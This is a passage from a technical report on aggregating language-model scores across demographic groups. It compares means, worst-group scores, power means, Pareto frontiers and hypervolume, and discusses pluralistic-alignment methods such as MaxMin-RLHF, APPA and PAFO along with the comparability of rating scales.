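Model B overtakes Model A at about p = 0.13, and Model C overtakes Model B only when p drops below about −170 (about −69 with equal weights). People who disagree about how much priority the worst-served group deserves could therefore still agree on Model B, unless their views are very close to one of the extremes. Publishing the range of p over which each model leads would show readers how much the choice of rule matters.

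The power mean is closely related to an inequality index that the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. Atkinson asked what income, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For group scores, the power mean answers the same question. At p = 0, Model A is as good as a model that scores 0.767 for everyone. Atkinson's index is the proportion of the mean lost to inequality:

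I = 1 − M_p / M₁

For Model A, this is about 0.04 at p = 0 (1 − 0.767/0.80) and about 0.11 at p = −1. For Model B, it is below 0.001 at both values of p.

Power means with p below 1 also fit prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished this view from valuing equality for its own sake. For Model A, a gain of 0.01 for Group 1 makes up for a loss of 0.07 for Group 3 when p = 1. The same gain makes up for a loss of only about 0.023 at p = 0 and about 0.008 at p = −1.

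Harsanyi's theorem counts against this approach. In the example with two people, X gives one person everything, Y gives the other everything, and Z gives both 0.5. With equal weights and p = 0.5, X and Y are each worth 0.25 and Z is worth 0.5, so a coin toss between X and Y can't be as good as Z, as Harsanyi's premises require. Someone who accepts all of those premises must therefore reject every p below 1, at least when the scores are utilities. Someone who rejects the Pareto premise because they care about how benefits are spread doesn't have this reason to object.

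Very low scores cause a practical problem when p is zero or negative, because a single score of zero makes the result zero. A model with scores of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.00 has the same equal-weight mean as Model A, 0.633, but a geometric mean of 0. Tiny differences between scores near zero can also change the result noticeably. If the score of a group with a weight of 0.1 drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the geometric mean falls by about a fifth.

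Developers who train models on feedback from several groups sometimes use a different bridge between the mean and the minimum. *APPA* takes as its starting point a formula from Park and colleagues (2024):

(1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(α·rᵢ) )

Here rᵢ is the reward from group i, a number used in training to score the model's response for that group, and N is the number of groups. At α = 0 the ordinary mean replaces the formula, and as α approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest reward. The roadmap's α runs in the opposite direction. With population weights instead of 1/N, Model A leads Model B by 0.781 to 0.772 at α = −1, but Model B leads by 0.772 to 0.757 at α = −2.

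### Gaps between groups

Some reports give the gap between the scores of the best-served and worst-served groups, which measures how unequal the scores are but not how high they are. Model C has a gap of 0, Model B 0.04, Model D 0.14 and Model A 0.60. A model that scored 0.10 for every group would tie with Model C for first place.

A developer can always close the gap by making the model worse for the groups it serves best. If Model B's scores for Groups 1 and 2 fell to 0.74, its gap would disappear and nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Parfit used it as an objection to the view that equality is good in itself, because that view implies such a change is an improvement in at least one way.

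The worst-group score neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down. If every group's score under Model B fell to that of the worst group, the worst-group score would still be 0.74. A power mean does penalize levelling down, because a lower score for any group lowers the result, and here it would fall from about 0.772 to 0.74. Atkinson's index would fall to zero, so when reported alone it has the same fault as the gap, which is that it rewards levelling down. A reader who saw both the index and the power mean would understand what had happened.

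### MaxMin-RLHF and the single reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train language models on people's preferences. Developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argued in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences.

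They call their main theorem an impossibility result. It shows that, judged by a particular group's preferences, the model that standard RLHF produces falls short of the best model for that group by at least a constant times ε(1 − η). Here η is the group's share of the feedback and, with two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences. The minimum shortfall is therefore larger for groups with unusual preferences, and it nearly doubles as a group's share falls from 50% to 10%.

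The theorem identifies a problem with pooling feedback, but it doesn't show that maximizing the minimum is the right response. If two groups want opposite things, no single model can be best for both, whichever aggregation rule the developer uses.

The method sorts people into clusters by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retraining each reward model on the people assigned to it. It repeats this until the clusters stop changing. The method then trains the language model in steps, each time finding the cluster with the lowest expected reward and updating the model to raise that cluster's reward.

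Chakraborty and colleagues tested the ordinary approach by training a single reward model on two simulated groups in different proportions. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred. The last column, calculated for this report from the group results, weights each group by its share of the users.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Equal-weight mean | Weighted by group size |
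|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The minority's accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.420, which is worse than guessing, while the size-weighted mean ends slightly higher than it began. The equal-weight mean, which the paper reports as total accuracy, falls to 0.568, but a reader couldn't tell from that figure alone that the reward model was wrong more than half the time for one of the groups.

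Chakraborty and colleagues then compared language models trained with MaxMin-RLHF and with a single reward model. GPT-4 judged their answers to 50 prompts against those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. On average over three datasets, the MaxMin models won 57.2% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences and 56.6% of those judged by the majority's. The single-reward models trained on 10:1 data won 45.4% and 55.0%, respectively.

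Part of that difference comes from the training data. The users behind MaxMin's two reward models were evenly split between the groups, so a fairer comparison is with the single-reward models trained on 1:1 data, which won 52.9% and 55.2%. The minority's advantage is then about 4 points instead of 12. GPT-4 simulated the people who supplied the preferences, so the experiment shows that the method can work on clearly separated groups, but not how it would perform on real groups.

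A smaller experiment with GPT-2 was easier still. The majority wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Since a review can easily be both, raising the minority's score barely lowered the majority's. If the groups' preferences had been directly opposed, raising one score would have lowered the other much more.

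### Average and worst-group results in APPA

Later methods still aim to help the worst-served group but combine feedback differently. *APPA* criticizes MaxMin-RLHF and another method from 2024, Group Robust Preference Optimization, for concentrating each update on the worst-served group and discarding what the other groups' feedback could contribute. It proposes weights that change during training, based on a running average of each group's past rewards. A group 0.1 behind another gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average.

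The APPA researchers tested this on two sets of survey questions. GLOBALQA has 2,554 questions from international surveys, with countries as the groups, and OQA has questions from American surveys, with demographic groups. In one task the model predicted what share of a group chose each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers by popularity. They used three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

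Each cell in the table shows the equal-weight mean of the group scores, followed by the worst-group score. All scores run from 0 to 1, but the measure differs between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task and model | Before training | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBALQA shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.682 / 0.672 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
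| GLOBALQA shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 / 0.659 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| GLOBALQA shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.723 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| GLOBALQA ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| GLOBALQA ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| GLOBALQA ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
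| OQA shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.763 / 0.658 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| OQA shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.681 / 0.561 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| OQA ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.383 / 0.255 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| OQA ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.364 / 0.231 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| OQA ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.334 / 0.218 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

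The mean and the worst-group score are best reported together, because the mean can rise while the worst-group score falls. On the GLOBALQA ranking task, training Gemma with the average rule raised its mean from 0.461 to 0.469 but lowered the worst country's score from 0.434 to 0.359. Qwen's mean on the OQA ranking task rose much more, from 0.334 to 0.424, and its worst-group score still dropped slightly.

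Training on the minimum didn't reliably produce the highest worst-group score. In three of the eleven rows, the minimum rule gave a lower worst-group score than the average rule did. APPA had the highest worst-group score of the three rules in nine rows and the highest mean in ten. In a twelfth combination, Qwen on the OQA shares task, APPA's mean was lower than the minimum rule's, at 0.780 against 0.823.

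The abstract claims an improvement in worst-group alignment of "up to 28%" over the average rule. This matches Gemma's GLOBALQA ranking result, where the score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. On the GLOBALQA shares task, the same model's worst-group score improved by about 4%. Many of the smaller differences in the table could be noise, since the results have no error ranges.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers trained and scored the models on predicted answers rather than the groups' actual ones. Each country had answered only some of the questions, so they used another model, PluralLLM, to predict how every group would answer. If PluralLLM's predictions for a country are wrong, a model can score well for that country by reproducing the same errors.

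The experiments also contain a clear case of levelling down. APPA's Fairness Index measures how evenly rewards are spread across groups on each question, and it equals 1 when they are identical. Before the reward-based training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the most common answer to each question. On the GLOBALQA ranking task, this made Gemma slightly fairer by the index, which rose from 0.827 to 0.831, but Gemma's mean score fell from 0.461 to 0.339 and its worst-group score fell from 0.434 to 0.329.

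### Which group is worst

A worst-group score doesn't show which group it belongs to. The APPA paper charts results for eight countries on the GLOBALQA shares task, and Gemma scores between 0.88 and 0.89 for all of them after APPA training. Its worst-group score on the same measure is 0.843, so the country with that score doesn't seem to be on the chart.

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) name the groups that are hardest to serve. They studied whether competition between AI companies could give users what they want even if no company shares the users' goals. Their guarantees get weaker as the error for the hardest-to-match user grows, so they needed to know how much the errors varied.

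Researchers took answers from American surveys and looked for the mix of language models that came closest to each demographic group's answers. When they divided people by a characteristic such as religion or income, the error for the hardest group to match was 5–20% above the average for that division. If the average error were 0.10, for example, the hardest group's would be between 0.105 and 0.12. Each group had its own mix, and these mixes matched the groups' answers better than the best single model did, so the figures don't show how well any one model serves anyone.

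Very conservative people were consistently the hardest political group to match. The hardest religious group was Protestants in a 2017 survey about gender and health, and agnostics in a 2021 survey about the economy and democracy. In the 2021 survey, the hardest income group was people earning $100,000 or more. The lowest-scoring group may therefore be large or wealthy, and it may change with the questions, so it is a poor stand-in for the least advantaged people in Rawls's theory. Two models with the same worst-group score may also score lowest on different groups, which readers can learn only if the report names the group.

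## Pareto comparison of models

Pareto comparison is a way to compare models without deciding how much one group's gain counts against another group's loss. Means, worst-group scores and power means all require that decision. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high for every group and higher for at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model in the comparison dominates.

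In the four-model example, Model B scores 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74 for the three groups and Model D scores 0.74, 0.71 and 0.60, so B dominates D. Model C scores 0.75 for every group, so it also dominates D. Models A, B and C each have the highest score for one group, so no model dominates them and they form the Pareto frontier.

The case for dropping Model D is strong. Model B has a higher mean than D under any weights, and a higher power mean for any p, so people who disagree about how to weigh the groups can still agree that B is better. They also don't need to agree that 0.75 means the same thing in Group 1 as in Group 3, because the comparison is only between B's and D's scores within each group.

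### A frontier model can fail a minority

Model A is on the Pareto frontier even though Group 3 finds only 30% of its responses acceptable, while Model D is off the frontier with 60%. Any model with the single highest score for one group is on the frontier, however badly it serves the others, so Model A would stay there even if its scores for Groups 2 and 3 fell to zero. Calling a model "Pareto-optimal" is therefore no evidence that it is safe for minorities. Model D's exclusion isn't evidence of harm either, because Model D would be on the frontier if developers withdrew Models B and C.

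*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with reward models trained to predict which response a user prefers. In its DSP dataset, 15% of users hold one of three minority preference types. The paper's method, also called PAFO, trains a specialist model for each group, then a single model to match whichever specialist fits the user. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The overall figure in the last row is an average of the two groups, weighted by their shares of users. The same calculation reproduces the published overall figures for the other rows.

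| Training method | Minority | Majority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.47 | 78.76 | 71.67 |
| P-RLHF (personalized) | 69.67 | 78.40 | 77.09 |
| Extra weight on minority data | 72.73 | 76.38 | 75.83 |
| Penalty for uneven rewards | 69.13 | 78.98 | 77.50 |
| PAFO | 74.47 | 78.72 | 78.08 |
| P-RLHF, then minority data only | 82.73 | 49.41 | 54.41 |

The last three methods are undominated. One of them, the model that finished training on minority data alone, does no better than chance for 85% of users. Zhao and colleagues call this model a "textbook Pareto failure", meaning that it helped the minority at the majority's expense. It is still on the Pareto frontier because no other method serves the minority as well.

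Giving minority data extra weight lowered overall accuracy from P-RLHF's 77.09 to 75.83, but this drop combines a gain of about 3 points for the minority with a loss of about 2 for the majority. PAFO dominates both methods, so the minority's gain didn't require the majority's loss. The researchers built the imbalance between groups into the dataset, so these results don't show how often real populations allow such an improvement.

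### Models that no weighted mean selects

Suppose three models serve two groups:

- Model P scores 0.90 and 0.30.
- Model Q scores 0.30 and 0.90.
- Model R scores 0.55 and 0.55.

None of the three models dominates another, and Model R has by far the best worst-group score. But R never has the highest weighted mean, whatever the weights. Its mean is always 0.55, while the means of P and Q always add up to 1.20, so at least one of them is 0.60 or higher.

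On a graph with one axis for each group, R lies below the straight line from P to Q. Optimization researchers call such a point "unsupported", and *ParetoChat* (2026) warns that weighted sums can miss these points when the options are discrete. Trying more weights doesn't help, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) notes in a study of engineering design. This matters for alignment because researchers often trace a frontier by varying the weights on two values. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) does this for helpfulness and harmlessness, and attributes the poorer frontiers of two earlier training methods to "rigid linear constraints".

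Defenders of the weighted mean can reasonably reply that a company that owns both P and Q could choose between them at random for each response. Each group would then find 60% of responses acceptable, more than with R. In general, if no weights select a model, some random mixture of the others scores higher for every group.

The reply fails if the company can deploy only one model. It also fails if each user keeps the model they first receive, because half of Group 1 would keep Model Q and reject seven in ten of its responses. If the company knows each user's group, it needs neither R nor the lottery, because it can give each group its preferred model and score 0.90 for both.

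Other rules do select R. Its equal-weight geometric mean is 0.55, against about 0.52 for P and Q. The weighted Tchebycheff rule finds each model's largest weighted shortfall from the best available score for each group, and selects the model for which this is smallest. With equal weights, that model is R, which falls 0.35 short for each group, while P and Q each fall 0.60 short for one group. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this rule to improve the software that runs AI agents, and notes that the rule's advantage matters only when objectives conflict. In one of the paper's tests, the frontier began with two options and ended with one that was best on both objectives.

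### Why the frontier grows with the number of groups

A model must at least tie in every group to dominate another, so each added group makes dominance rarer. Suppose 20 models have independent random scores for two groups. Sort them by their Group 1 scores, best first. Only the nine models above the tenth can dominate it, and they fail to do so if the tenth has the highest Group 2 score of the first ten, which has a probability of 1/10. Adding up these probabilities for all 20 positions gives the expected size of the frontier:

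1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

With three groups, the tenth model is undominated if it is on the frontier of the first ten for Groups 2 and 3. The expected size of that frontier, by the same sum, is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93, so the tenth model's chance of being on it is about 2.93/10 = 0.293. Adding the chances for all 20 models gives an expected frontier size of about 7.3 for three groups. Repeating this step gives the expected size for more groups.

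| Number of groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated models out of 20 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 16.5 | 19.7 |

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, proved that for a large number of models, n, no dominated models remain beyond around 2.885 × ln n groups. For 20 models, the formula gives between eight and nine groups. If the scores that Petrova and colleagues collected for 28 models and 22 groups were independent, the chance that any model dominated another would be less than 1 in 5,000.

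In real data, scores usually rise and fall together, which leaves fewer models on the frontier. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) analyzed human votes on 35 models for five types of task. Only three models were undominated, whereas about 21 or 22 would be if the scores were independent. The paper counts a model as dominated only if another scores strictly higher on every task, so the usual definition would leave at most three. In two smaller datasets, three of 12 models were undominated on eight kinds of image task, and five of eight models were undominated on nine kinds of search.

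Models that write better code tend to be better at mathematics too, but groups with conflicting values may not prefer the same models. If two groups rank the models in exactly opposite orders, every model is on the Pareto frontier.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, paired helpfulness with each of seven other values, some that agree with it and some that conflict. They trained small language models with different weights on the two values in a pair and had a reward model score the answers to 400 prompts. Before this training, people's ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.98. Every model trained on that pair dominated the starting one. At one setting, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. For helpfulness and concision, people's ratings favored different responses in 77% of response pairs, and no setting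 improved both values. A developer would have to choose a trade-off between helpfulness and concision but not between helpfulness and correctness, and an average of the two scores wouldn't reveal which case applied.

Some trade-offs may come from the measurement. In another dataset, with ratings from GPT-4, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following all correlated strongly with helpfulness. Yet every trained model scored below its starting point on the second value. The trained models had started writing long, repetitive answers of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They trained each model only once, so small differences between settings could also be due to chance.

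When two values conflict, the Pareto frontier shows how much of one must be given up to gain more of the other. *EvoPref* (2026), which produces many versions of a model instead of one, found some with helpfulness above 0.85 and harmlessness of 0.76, and others with helpfulness of 0.72 and harmlessness above 0.95.

### Tolerances and confidence intervals

A trivial difference can prevent one model from strictly dominating another. On DSP, PAFO raised minority accuracy by 43 points over standard training, but it doesn't dominate standard training because majority accuracy fell by 0.04 points. An evaluator could instead say that one model beats another if no group loses more than a set tolerance and at least one group gains more than that. With a tolerance of half a point, PAFO beats standard training.

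In the four-model example, Model B dominates Model C under a tolerance of 0.02, because Model C leads by only 0.01 for Group 3. Model A remains undominated because no other model scores close to its 0.90 for Group 1.

Tolerances have two costs. Small losses can accumulate, so a developer who allows a loss of 0.02 with each release could take 0.20 from the same group over ten releases. A tolerance can also send the comparison in a circle, as it did with leximin, and here a circle can eliminate every model. Take three models with three groups and the same tolerance of 0.02:

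| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 |
| Second | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| Third | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.700 |

The second model beats the first, scoring 0.03 higher for Group 1 and 0.015 lower for each of the other two groups. The third beats the second in the same way, and the first beats the third. The frontier is therefore empty, because every model is beaten by another.

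Uncertainty in the scores raises a related problem. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on their ratings with two methods, DPO and GRPO, and measured the average change in two qualities.

| Training method and target | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, toxicity | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| DPO, both qualities | 0.159 | 0.084 |
| DPO, emotional awareness | 0.146 | 0.083 |
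| GRPO, both qualities | 0.020 | 0.029 |

All three DPO versions dominate GRPO. Training with DPO on both qualities also dominates training on emotional awareness alone, but only by 0.013 and 0.001, and neither difference is statistically significant. The top two rows are undominated and look like a trade-off, but only the difference in toxicity is significant. The evidence that the second method is worse on toxicity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is better on the other measure.

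Evaluators who use confidence intervals in the comparison can require a clear lead for every group before removing a model, but then small groups with wide intervals will keep almost every model on the frontier. If they require only that no group shows a clear loss, they will remove more models, but they can easily mistake a small group's real loss for noise. It is safer to remove a model only when, for each group, the data rule out a loss larger than the tolerance.

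Shan and colleagues' algorithm collects votes until it can identify the frontier with a chosen level of confidence, concentrating on models that it can't yet place on or off the frontier. With the level set at 95%, it found the correct frontier in all 100 trials on each of three datasets, although "correct" here meant the frontier in the votes that the trials drew from. In the hardest cases, the algorithm needs roughly four times as many votes when the margin between models is half as large.

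### Minimum scores for each group

A floor, such as the 0.70 in the restricted-utility example, removes Model A, but a tolerance or a confidence interval does not. Evaluators can apply the floor before or after finding the frontier and get the same result, because any model that dominates a passing model must also pass. They can also set different floors for different groups, which avoids assuming that the same score means the same thing for every group.

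Setting a floor on every group's score may rule out every model. For example, none of the four models scores at least 0.76 for every group. That result is still useful to a buyer, who learns that no available model meets the standard.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, applied minimum scores for groups to a different decision, namely whose preferences a developer should collect from people and whose an AI system should guess. They score each person from 0 to 1 by how accurately the resulting labels match that person's preferences. Spending the collection budget to maximize the mean score can leave one group's score arbitrarily close to zero, even when another allocation would give that group a perfect score and meet the other group's minimum. They also prove that if some allocation meets every group's minimum, then for some choice of group weights, an allocation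 with the highest weighted mean also meets them.

The second result doesn't carry over to a choice among finished models. A developer can shift a labeling budget between people one label at a time, but a buyer has to take P, Q or R as it is. With a floor of 0.50 for both groups, only Model R passes, and no choice of weights ranks it first.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a frontier to a single number. The evaluator chooses a reference point, which is a poor score for each group, and measures the region between that point and the models' scores, counting any overlap once. This region is an area for two groups and a volume for three. For a single model, hypervolume is the product of the model's margins over the reference point. With a reference of zero for every group, Model A gets 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.189 and Model B gets 0.439, which gives the same ranking as the equal-weight geometric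 mean.

Researchers usually apply hypervolume to a set of models that offer different trade-offs. Suppose one company sells Models P and Q and another sells only Model R. With a reference point of zero for both groups, P and Q together cover an area of 0.45 and R covers about 0.30. With a reference point of 0.30 for both groups, R covers 0.0625, while P and Q cover no area because each scores no higher than 0.30 for one of the groups.

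There is no agreed way to choose the reference point when the user's preferences are unclear, according to *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020). One rule, used in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), takes the worst score on each objective among a pool of undominated solutions and subtracts a tenth of the range. Applied to P, Q and R, it sets the reference at 0.24 for both groups, and R leads P and Q by 0.096 to 0.076. If a third company then enters a model that scores 0.95 for Group 1 and 0.05 for Group 2, the reference falls to 0.235 for Group 1 and −0.035 for Group 2. P and Q now lead R by 0.262 to 0.184, although neither of the first two companies has changed its models.

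## What each rule assumes about the scales

A hypervolume ranking can reverse when the evaluator moves the reference point. Means and worst-group scores have a similar weakness, because groups may use the same scale differently. An equal-weight mean assumes that a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 in Group 3 is worth the same as a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 in Group 1. The worst-group score assumes that 0.74 in Group 3 is worse than 0.75 in Group 1. The evaluator can't confirm either assumption from the scores alone.

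Economists face the same problem when they compare different people's welfare. Kenneth Arrow allowed only each person's ranking of the options, and his impossibility theorem applies when no other information is available. In 1970, Amartya Sen proposed that a rule could start from numbers for each person's welfare, provided it used only meaningful comparisons between those numbers (Roberts 2006, *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*).

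### Levels, differences and zeros

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison. With groups in place of people and models in place of options, they are:

- Level comparisons, such as whether Group 3 is worse served by Model B than Group 1 is by Model C.
- Difference comparisons (also called unit comparisons), such as whether Group 3 gains more from a switch of models than Group 1 loses.
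- Zero comparisons, such as whether a group's score lies above or below a fixed point that separates good service from bad.

The formal theory describes what is comparable by listing the changes to the scores that lose no information, just as converting centimeters to inches loses none. Suppose we replace each of a group's scores s with a·s + b, where a is positive. If a must be the same for every group but b can vary, differences are comparable between groups but levels are not. If a and b must both be the same for every group, both differences and levels are comparable. If b must also be zero, the scale has a meaningful zero. When only levels are comparable, any change that preserves order is allowed, as long as it is the same for every group.

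A rule suits a given kind of data if its ranking stays the same whenever the scores are re-expressed without losing information. The philosopher Jacob Nebel distinguishes real changes in well-being from changes in the unit that represents it. The ranking may well change if Group 3 comes to like a model more, but it shouldn't change because someone relabeled Group 3's scale.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, showed how much depends on this. They started with three conditions: the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare under those two, a Pareto principle holds, and swapping people's names makes no difference. If differences are comparable but levels aren't, the plain sum is the only rule that meets all three. If levels are comparable but differences aren't, and we add two mild conditions, leximin is the only one. The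 sum meets the two added conditions as well, so the whole disagreement between the two rules comes down to which comparisons are meaningful.

Knowing the differences within each group is no help without a link between groups. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility returns in that case.

| Rule | What must be comparable | Changes that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto comparison | Only the order of models within each group | Any order-preserving change, different for each group |
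| Floor for each group | Order within each group, and the meaning of the floor | Any order-preserving change, if the floor moves with the scores |
| Weighted mean | Differences between groups | Adding a different constant to each group's scores |
| Minimum and leximin | Levels between groups | The same order-preserving change to every group |
| Gap between best- and worst-served groups | Levels and differences | The same stretch and shift for every group |
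| Power means other than p = 1 and p = 0 | Levels, differences and a shared zero | The same stretch for every group, with no shift |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | A meaningful zero within each group | A different stretch for each group, with no shift |

The arithmetic mean (p = 1) assumes less about the scales than the other power means. Most of the others need a meaningful zero because they become more protective as a group's score falls. In Roberts's two-person example, a rule treats welfare levels of 8 and 14 as equal to 10 and 10, so a loss of 2 for the first person balances a gain of 4 for the second. If only levels and differences are meaningful, the rule must also treat 6 and 18 as equal to 10 and 10, because that is the same trade at twice the size. Under the geometric mean, however, a loss of 2 from 10 and 10 balances a gain of 2.5, but a loss of 4 requires a gain of about 6.7. The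 required gain can more than double only because the geometric mean depends on how close the first person's welfare is to zero.

Evaluators can shift the zero point of a rating scale without noticing, and this can change which model has the higher geometric mean. Suppose two groups of equal weight give one model average ratings of 5 and 1, and give another model 2 and 2. The geometric means are about 2.24 and 2, so the first model ranks higher. If the evaluator codes the same five answer options from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the geometric means become 0 and 1, and the second model ranks higher. The recoding doesn't change the models' order under the arithmetic mean or the minimum.

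### Two tests on the four models

For the first test, suppose Group 3's raters reject some responses that equally satisfied people in other groups would accept, so the evaluator adds 0.10 to every Group 3 score to correct for this. For the second, suppose the scores come from reward models and have no fixed unit, so Group 3's scale could just as well be five times as wide. The table shows the equal-weight mean and the minimum in each case.

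| Model | Mean, original | Minimum, original | Mean, Group 3 + 0.10 | Minimum, Group 3 + 0.10 | Mean, Group 3 × 5 | Minimum, Group 3 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.633 | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 1.033 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.760 | 0.74 | 0.793 | 0.76 | 1.747 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.750 | 0.75 | 0.783 | 0.75 | 1.750 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.683 | 0.60 | 0.717 | 0.70 | 1.483 | 0.71 |

Adding 0.10 to Group 3's scores raises every model's mean by 0.033, so the order by mean stays the same. On the minimum, Model B overtakes Model C by 0.76 to 0.75, because Group 3 is no longer Model B's lowest-scoring group. A correction of just over 0.01 would have been enough for this change. Model A also replaces Model B as the winner on the population-weighted geometric mean, where it trailed 0.767 to 0.772 before the correction and leads 0.789 to 0.782 after it.

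Stretching Group 3's scale by a factor of four ties Models B and C on the mean, and a factor of five puts Model C ahead. A fivefold stretch affects the mean ranking in the same way as giving Group 3 five times the weight, and Group 3 is the only group that prefers Model C. The ranking is even more sensitive to the stretch with population weights. Model B overtakes Model A once the factor exceeds about 1.64, and at a factor of five Model A drops from first to last. The minimum also changes, because stretching a scale changes the scores themselves as well as the differences between them.

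Neither test affects the Pareto frontier, which still consists of Models A, B and C.

In practice, evaluators who can defend level comparisons can probably defend difference comparisons too. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, anyone who can compare levels in all cases can also compare differences. D'Aspremont and Gevers likewise thought that a planner who allows comparisons between people has little reason to allow only one kind. Switching from the mean to the minimum therefore doesn't avoid doubts about the scales.

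### Where the scales don't match

The most familiar problem is rating style. Some people avoid the ends of a five-point scale and others use them freely, and these habits can differ between cultures. Ali and colleagues found a gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings, which might mean that the responses bothered men less, or that men needed a worse response before choosing the same number. On OvertonBench, coverage requires an average rating of 4, so a group that rarely gives a 5 could seem neglected when its members are only reserved in their ratings.

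People can use a scale differently even when its endpoints are the same. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) assumes that people compress their satisfaction into a bounded range when they report it, and points out that this doesn't make the reports comparable. Asking people to choose between two responses helps more, because being equally harsh on both doesn't change which one a rater prefers. But these choices don't record how satisfied people are with either response. A group that finds both useless still has to pick one or call it a tie.

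Reward models have the same problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. A difference of 1 means that the rater picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 5 means about 99.3%. The unit therefore depends on how consistently people choose. If Group 3's raters care no more than Group 1's but choose much more consistently, Group 3's rewards can be five times as far apart as Group 1's, as in the second test.

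The zero point of each scale isn't fixed either. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that choices determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to an added constant, and that scores from two domains can't be meaningfully compared unless some choice data links the domains. The same applies to separate reward models for separate groups. The developers of MaxMin-RLHF therefore need some other way to align the constants before the method can identify the worst-served cluster. Summing scores avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the units. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) points out that doubling one person's reward function can change which AI policy has the highest total.

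When members of a group disagree, the share who prefer each response doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60 of 100 members prefer response X to response Y. If the 60 care only slightly and the 40 care a great deal, the group's average satisfaction may be higher with Y, but the split would still be 60–40 if the strengths were reversed. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that average utility cannot be recovered when each user makes only one comparison. A reward model for this group gives X and Y only slightly different scores, which a reader could easily mistake for indifference.

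Disagreement within a group also limits how high a model can score. Suppose 90% of one group choose the same answer to a question, while the most popular answer in another group gets 40%. A model that gives each group its most popular answer matches 90% of people in the first group and 40% in the second, even though no single answer could match more people in either group.

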